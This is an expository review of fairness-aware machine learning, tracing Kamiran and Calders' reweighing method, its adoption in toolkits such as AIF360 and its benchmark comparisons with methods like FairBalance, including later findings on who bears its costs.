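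Earlier discrimination raises the same difficulty. If schools discourage girls from computing, fewer women will apply for computer science, and under the formula this counts as the women's choice. If mothers work shorter hours because their partners do not share the childcare, the difference in pay counts as explained. Whether employers and universities should make up for such disadvantages is a political and legal question. Requiring demographic parity implies that they should, at least for the decision at hand, while allowing an explanatory attribute implies that they need not.

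Explaining a difference statistically is not enough to justify it legally. Under the EU directive on racial equality, which the 2013 book quotes, a rule that disadvantages an ethnic group must have a legitimate aim and use appropriate and necessary means. The 2011 paper describes an American lawsuit against a consultancy firm that rejected job applicants with criminal records. The records correlated with race, and by the paper's account the court considered them irrelevant to the screening. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) discusses the possibility that some algorithmic decisions may count as direct discrimination in EU law, which generally cannot be objectively justified. In such cases no attribute could justify the gap, however much of it the attribute explained.

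Later summaries sometimes omit these conditions. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) adopts explainable and unexplainable discrimination as two of its categories and cites Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders for them, which is direct evidence of influence. But the survey calls explainable discrimination "acceptable and legal" because other attributes can explain it, while the original work requires the law or an expert to approve the attribute first.

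Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that a computer cannot make this judgement under EU law. European courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a gap matters and what justifies it. The three researchers want to keep that flexibility while giving courts consistent statistics, so they propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It is the disadvantaged group's share of rejected applicants minus its share of accepted ones, calculated within each category, such as a university programme, and then averaged with weights for category size. In the example above, women make up 58% of all rejected applicants and 32% of all accepted ones, a disparity of 26 points. The disparity is 11 points within medicine and 7 within computer science, so the conditional figure is 9.

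Amazon has since built the measure into SageMaker Clarify, its software for checking models for bias. The measure uses the same idea as the 2011 formula, and both show that the choice of programme accounts for only part of the women's disadvantage. This similarity does not prove that one came from the other, since the Berkeley analysis had already compared men and women within departments in 1975. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) generalises the idea further. It defines conditional parity as equal outcomes among people who share a characteristic, which someone must choose, and shows that demographic parity and equalized odds are both special cases.

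### Calders' students in Antwerp

Calders' later doctoral students in Antwerp have questioned the assumptions behind the early methods, including his own. A University of Antwerp page describes three of their projects, part of a programme on fairness in digital taxation. The insurer AXA paid for Marco Favier's research, the Flemish government for Ewoenam Kwaku Tokpo's and the university for Daphne Lenders'.

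In *How to be fair?* (2023), Favier, Calders and two colleagues studied two of the problems from the 2013 chapter, wrong labels and biased samples. They showed mathematically that the right remedy depends on how the bias arose, and that minimising a fairness measure does not always lead to the fairest result. Suppose, for example, that a bank lends to 100 men and 100 women and half of each group repay, but the bank loses the records of 25 of the women who repaid. Of the 75 women left in the data, 25, or 33%, repaid. Massaging would close the gap with the men by recording some women who defaulted as having repaid. Reweighing would leave the records unchanged, but it would set both groups' repayment rates at 43% instead of the true 50%.

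In *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024), Favier and Calders prove that researchers' usual assumption that the more accurate of two equally fair models is better is justified only if the bias depends solely on the sensitive attribute and leaves the order of people within each group unchanged. The fixed bonus and penalty in the 2011 paper are a bias of this kind, and if real bias is that simple, many of the field's elaborate methods are unnecessary. But if employers reject mothers more often than other women, for instance, the bias is more complicated, and the borderline women whom massaging selects may not be the ones who suffered discrimination. In *Cherry on the cake* (2025), they show that models trained to be both accurate and fair by some measure often have to select weaker members of a disadvantaged group over stronger ones.

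In 2012, Kamiran and Calders left open the problem of how to judge a method when the labels themselves are biased. Lenders (2024) addressed it in a doctoral thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, which describes a dataset with both fair and biased labels for the same people. Lenders and Calders took existing data on whether high-school students had passed an exam. They asked volunteers to predict the students' grades from descriptions, which brought the volunteers' stereotypes into the predictions. A researcher can train a model on the biased predictions and test it against the real results. Some methods that did well on the usual fairness measures were not good at recovering the real results. This test is more informative than a comparison with biased labels, but it treats the exam results as fair, so it does not count any disadvantage that affected the students' schooling.

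In the thesis, Lenders also argues against judging a system by a single number such as the discrimination score. One chapter improves situation testing, the comparison of a person with similar people, and checks whether it still works when part of a gap is explainable. Another presents a classifier that makes no decision if its prediction seems discriminatory and instead passes the case to a human expert with an explanation. Kamiran's reject-option method, by contrast, changed uncertain predictions automatically. Two of the Pisa researchers, Dino Pedreschi and Fosca Giannotti, co-wrote the paper on Lenders's classifier.

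Calders has also worked with Sofie Goethals and David Martens on explaining individual decisions. In *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models* (2023), they distinguish explicit bias, where a model uses the sensitive attribute itself, from implicit bias, which works through apparently neutral attributes.

Tokpo studied gender bias in language models, which learn from text rather than tables of past decisions. In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Calders and two colleagues tested techniques meant to remove such bias from a model's internal representation of words. The techniques often hid the bias from the measures used to detect it, but much of the information about gender remained. No technique used alone consistently made text classifiers' decisions fairer. This resembles the redlining effect in tables. The dblp bibliography lists a 2025 article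 by Calders and three co-authors on gender bias in stories that language models wrote about heroes and heroines.

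## How reweighing became a standard baseline after 2016

Fair classification was a small research field until 2016. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on methods for reducing bias in classifiers that work with tables of data. Fewer than 10 came from each year between 2009 and 2016, then 20 from 2017 and 46 from 2018. Researchers proposing new methods needed established ones to compare them with, and reweighing became one of these baselines.

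### Why the field grew

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. Northpointe, which developed the program, disputed the analysis. The argument was largely about which measure of fairness was right, and it brought the subject to public attention. It also gave researchers a new dataset. Of the 324 publications in the survey that report experiments, 166 used it.

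The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) first met in 2018, under the name FAT*, and gave the subject its own venue, but most work on methods appeared elsewhere. FAccT published 13 of the 341 papers, while NeurIPS and ICML, two large general machine learning conferences, published 65.

None of this shows that Calders and Kamiran caused the growth. Their papers were among the three to seven published each year before it, so later researchers had few others to build on. Hort and colleagues found that publications from those early years have many citations on average, and give the same explanation. The discrimination score also remained in use and was the most common of the 109 fairness metrics in the survey, used in 136 publications. However, it is a difference between two rates, which is too simple a measure to trace to one source.

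### Reweighing in software

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented IBM's open-source toolkit AIF360, which was designed to help companies use algorithms from fairness research and to give researchers a common way to share and compare them. The first version had nine algorithms for reducing bias. The toolkit includes reweighing among its pre-processing methods and Kamiran's reject-option classification among its post-processing methods.

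Bellamy and colleagues describe two earlier packages that also drew on this research. Themis-ml offered reject-option classification and relabelling, citing Kamiran and Calders' 2012 article for the latter. Fairness Comparison, a collection of code for comparing methods, included Calders and Verwer's naive Bayes method, which trains a separate model for each group.

Fairlearn, another well-known toolkit, is an exception. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) provides standard information sheets for 24 implementations of bias mitigation methods. Four are from Fairlearn, and none of those is reweighing. The closest is reductions, which trains a series of models and varies the weight given to errors on each example. Reweighing also changes the weight of errors, but it sets the weights once, before training, and does not check the result.

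To use reweighing in AIF360, a developer converts the data to the toolkit's format and specifies the sensitive attribute and the favourable label. The toolkit calculates the weights with the 2009 formula and attaches one to each row.

The weights have no effect until a learning algorithm uses them. Many algorithms look for the model with the smallest loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. With weights, they minimise

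(1/*N*) × sum over all *N* people of (weight × loss for that person)

so the learner must accept a weight for each example. If it does not, a developer can draw a new training set at random from the old one, with each person's chance of selection proportional to their weight.

The same formula can handle several sensitive attributes if the developer treats each combination as a group. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, note that *n* attributes with two values each give 2^(*n*+1) weights, so sex alone needs four and sex and race together need eight. Grouping by combination is one way to approach the case of black women, which Kamiran and Calders left to future work, but some combinations may contain too few people for a reliable weight.

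### Use as a baseline

Hort and colleagues found that 308 of the 324 publications with experiments compared their method with something else, most often the same classifier without any treatment. Of the 341 bias-reduction methods in their collection, 137 had been used for comparison in at least one other publication, and the 2012 article by Kamiran and Calders was among the five used most. Of the other four, two add fairness constraints to training, one trains the classifier against an adversary trained to predict the sensitive attribute, and one is a post-processing method.

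This is the most direct evidence that the work became a standard baseline, but the count is for the whole article, which also covers massaging and sampling, so it does not show how many researchers chose reweighing.

Its availability in software toolkits such as AIF360 probably helped reweighing become a standard baseline. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) included all ten methods listed on AIF360's homepage, following earlier studies that had used the same toolkit. Defrance and colleagues object that researchers often test new methods against a small, established set, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and ignore more recent work, although some of the old methods may not be realistic options in practice.

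Reweighing is also a surprising choice, since massaging and preferential sampling did better in Kamiran and Calders' own tests. Researchers probably chose it for practical reasons, although this is an inference from how the methods work. Reweighing has no ranker or settings to choose, so two researchers with the same data will get the same weights. It is also easier to defend than massaging, because it does not change the labels, and it works with many kinds of learner.

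Reweighing is also fast. In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) measured a median runtime of 1.23 seconds on the US census data with reweighing and 1.18 seconds without any treatment. Fair-SMOTE, a method that generates artificial training examples, took 143 seconds.

Researchers continue to extend the method. *FairReweighing* (2025) adapts it to regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a salary, instead of a class. Regression has no fixed combinations of group and label to count, so *FairReweighing* estimates how common each value is.

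### Tests against other methods

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested 17 methods, counting variants of the same algorithm separately, on eight tasks from five datasets. For each task they trained seven kinds of model, including four neural networks, and repeated every run 50 times, each time with a new random split of the data. They used 11 measures of predictive performance and four of fairness.

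Reweighing did the least damage to performance. It caused a significant loss in 27% of the combinations of task, model and measure, compared with an average of 53% for all methods. It was also one of only seven methods that significantly improved fairness in more than half of the combinations. Other methods reduced the discrimination score more. Reweighing's average rank on that measure was 5, behind a version of Kamiran's reject-option method at 4 and a method called learning fair representations at 2. Learning fair representations replaces the data with a new version that hides the sensitive attribute, and it damaged performance more than any other method.

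To judge fairness and performance together, the researchers compared methods with a deliberately crude one that replaces a random share of a model's predictions, from 10% to 100%, with the most common label. This makes the groups' results more alike but the predictions worse, and any sensible method should offer a better trade-off.

| Result for reweighing | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Fairness and performance both improved | 27% |
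| Fairness improved at a lower cost than with the crude alternative | 50% |
| Fairness and performance both got worse | 12% |
| Other results | 11% |

The first two rows add up to 77%, the highest figure for any method. Chen and colleagues suggest that reweighing did well because it adds no noise to the attributes or labels. But the standard was low, and reweighing still failed to meet it in almost a quarter of runs. Even the most successful method was best in only 30% of cases.

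A later benchmark, FairPrep, covers only pre-processing. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, built it on AIF360 and measured the gap between groups in the rate of positive labels before and after each treatment. The figures below are the disadvantaged group's rate minus the favoured group's, so they have the opposite sign to the discrimination score.

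| Dataset | Original labels | Reweighing | Optimised pre-processing | Learning fair representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | −0.195 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.043 |
| COMPAS | −0.135 | 0 | −0.054 | −0.008 |
| German credit | −0.075 | 0 | −0.052 | 0 |

The reweighing formula chooses the weights that make the gap zero, so the zeros for reweighing are not an experimental finding. The zero in the last column is no better as evidence, because learning fair representations closed the gap by giving all 1,000 people in the German data the positive label, which makes the data useless. A fourth method, the disparate impact remover, left all three gaps unchanged. It changes attributes and not labels, so a measure based on labels could not have detected any benefit, although Oldfield and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method has limited effect.

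The researchers trained logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted evidence from each attribute, on the census data and tried every cut-off for a positive prediction from 0.01 to 0.99. After reweighing, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions was closer to zero across this range, and accuracy averaged over the two labels was about the same as before. They report these results as curves, for one dataset and one type of model. Reweighing made the gap in predictions smaller but did not remove it, although it had removed the gap in the training data.

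The weights had no effect on the decision tree for the ten job applicants, and the same can happen with any model flexible enough to memorise its training data. Such a model has zero loss for each person, and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. A developer therefore has to measure the predictions on new data.

Saini and colleagues tested whether other weights would give better results. Their genetic algorithm starts with sets of random weights between 0 and 2, trains models with each set, and then combines and slightly alters the sets that do best on accuracy and fairness. As in reweighing, everyone in the same group with the same label gets the same weight.

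On 11 datasets, the search found better compromises between fairness and performance than either the formula or equal weights. The advantage was clearest for demographic parity, the goal reweighing was designed for. So the weights that balance the training data often don't produce the most balanced predictions. The search is much slower, though, because it trains ten models to evaluate each set of weights, while the formula only requires counting examples.

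### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Balanced predictions may still be unfair by another standard, equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom it accepts.

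Equalized odds and demographic parity conflict in the example of the ten applicants. A classifier that reproduces all ten labels has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes, so it satisfies equalized odds, but its discrimination score is 40%. To reach demographic parity, it can accept one more woman and one fewer man. The true positive rate is then 100% for women and 75% for men, and the false positive rate is 33% for women and zero for men, so equalized odds no longer holds.

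The better condition depends on whether the labels are correct. Yu and colleagues assume that they are, and chose equalized odds because a perfect classifier should then count as fair. If the labels record an employer's prejudice, a classifier that copies it would still satisfy equalized odds.

FairBalance is a small change to reweighing. It weights each person by the size of their group divided by the number of people in that group with the same label.

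| Applicants | Number | Weight in reweighing | Weight in FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who got the job | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Women who did not | 3 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Men who got the job | 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Men who did not | 1 | 2 | 5 |

FairBalance gives each of the four rows a total weight of 5, so each group is half positive and half negative, instead of 60% positive as with reweighing.

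Yu and colleagues proved that this difference matters. They considered a logistic regression model whose weighted errors cancel out within each group. Let *a* be the average probability that the model gives to people in a group who have a positive label, and *b* the average for those with a negative label. The errors cancel out if

*b* = *r* × (1 − *a*)

where *r* is the weighted number of positive labels divided by the weighted number of negative ones. FairBalance makes *r* equal to 1, so *a* + *b* = 1 in every group. In reweighing, *r* is 6/4 = 1.5 for the ten applicants. If *a* were 0.8 for men and 0.7 for women, *b* would be 0.3 for men and 0.45 for women. The sums would be 1.1 and 1.15, so the model would favour women slightly on average.

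Equal sums of the true and false positive rates are only part of equalized odds, which requires each rate to be equal across groups. With FairBalance, men could have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, while women have 0.7 and 0.3. Both pairs add up to 1, but the model is more accurate for men. The model in the proof also uses the sensitive attribute to make predictions, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid.

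The researchers tested the methods with logistic regression on eight datasets, each split at random 30 times. The table shows median results on test data for two of the datasets, where sex and race together define four groups. The "average odds gap" is half the largest difference between any two groups in the sum of their true and false positive rates.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Average odds gap | Largest gap in true positive rate |
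|---|---|---|---|
| US census, no treatment | 85% | 14 points | 19 points |
| US census, reweighing | 84% | 8 points | 17 points |
| US census, FairBalance | 81% | 3 points | 8 points |
| COMPAS, no treatment | 67% | 31 points | 23 points |
| COMPAS, reweighing | 67% | 7 points | 11 points |
| COMPAS, FairBalance | 66% | 5 points | 7 points |

Reweighing therefore moved both models towards equalized odds, although it was not designed to. FairBalance did better on these measures but lost more accuracy, especially on the census data. One likely reason is that only 24% of people in that dataset have a high income, so weighting the labels equally makes the model predict high incomes too often. But when the researchers compared true positive rates using the predicted probabilities, reweighing was in the top rank on six of the eight datasets and FairBalance on four.

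### Who bears the cost

A smaller gap between groups can mean that one group is doing better or that the other is doing worse. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied this using simulated data with labels they knew were correct. In the medical uses they had in mind, a positive label means that a patient has a condition, and a false negative is a missed case. They varied the size of one group and how common the condition was in it, and drew 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each setting.

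The harm was greatest when the condition was more common in a minority. In that setting, the minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighing raised the share of cases missed in the minority by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have thought reweighing had worked. The pattern was the same for six types of classifier.

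Most of the adjustment falls on the smaller group because the larger group dominates the overall rate. In this setting, 10.7% of the whole population has the condition, so a minority patient with it gets a weight of 10.7/13.5 = 0.79 and a majority patient with it gets 10.7/10 = 1.07. Minority patients with the condition therefore count for less in training. If the groups were the same size, the overall rate would be 11.75%, and the weights would be 0.87 and 1.18.

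Ionescu and colleagues do not conclude that reweighing is always harmful. They use postpartum depression as an example. If the condition really is more common among minority women and doctors record it accurately, reweighing will cause more missed cases. If doctors screen these women less often, the records will make the condition look rarer than it is, and reweighing may partly correct the error. The data alone do not show which is true. Kamiran and Calders faced the same uncertainty with their mortgage and employment scenarios, but a wrong assumption is more dangerous in medicine because it can lead to a missed diagnosis.

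The software's documentation gives developers little help with this choice. Defrance and colleagues checked the online documentation of 20 implementations for eight kinds of information. For reweighing in AIF360, they could not find any explanation of the general approach, the definition of fairness it is meant to satisfy, whether it guarantees a result, or which combinations of sensitive attributes it can handle. Their own sheet fills some of these gaps and lists the census, German credit and COMPAS data as datasets on which the method has been tested. They also cite researchers who recently judged these three datasets unsuitable for comparing such methods. Much of the evidence on reweighing comes from these datasets.
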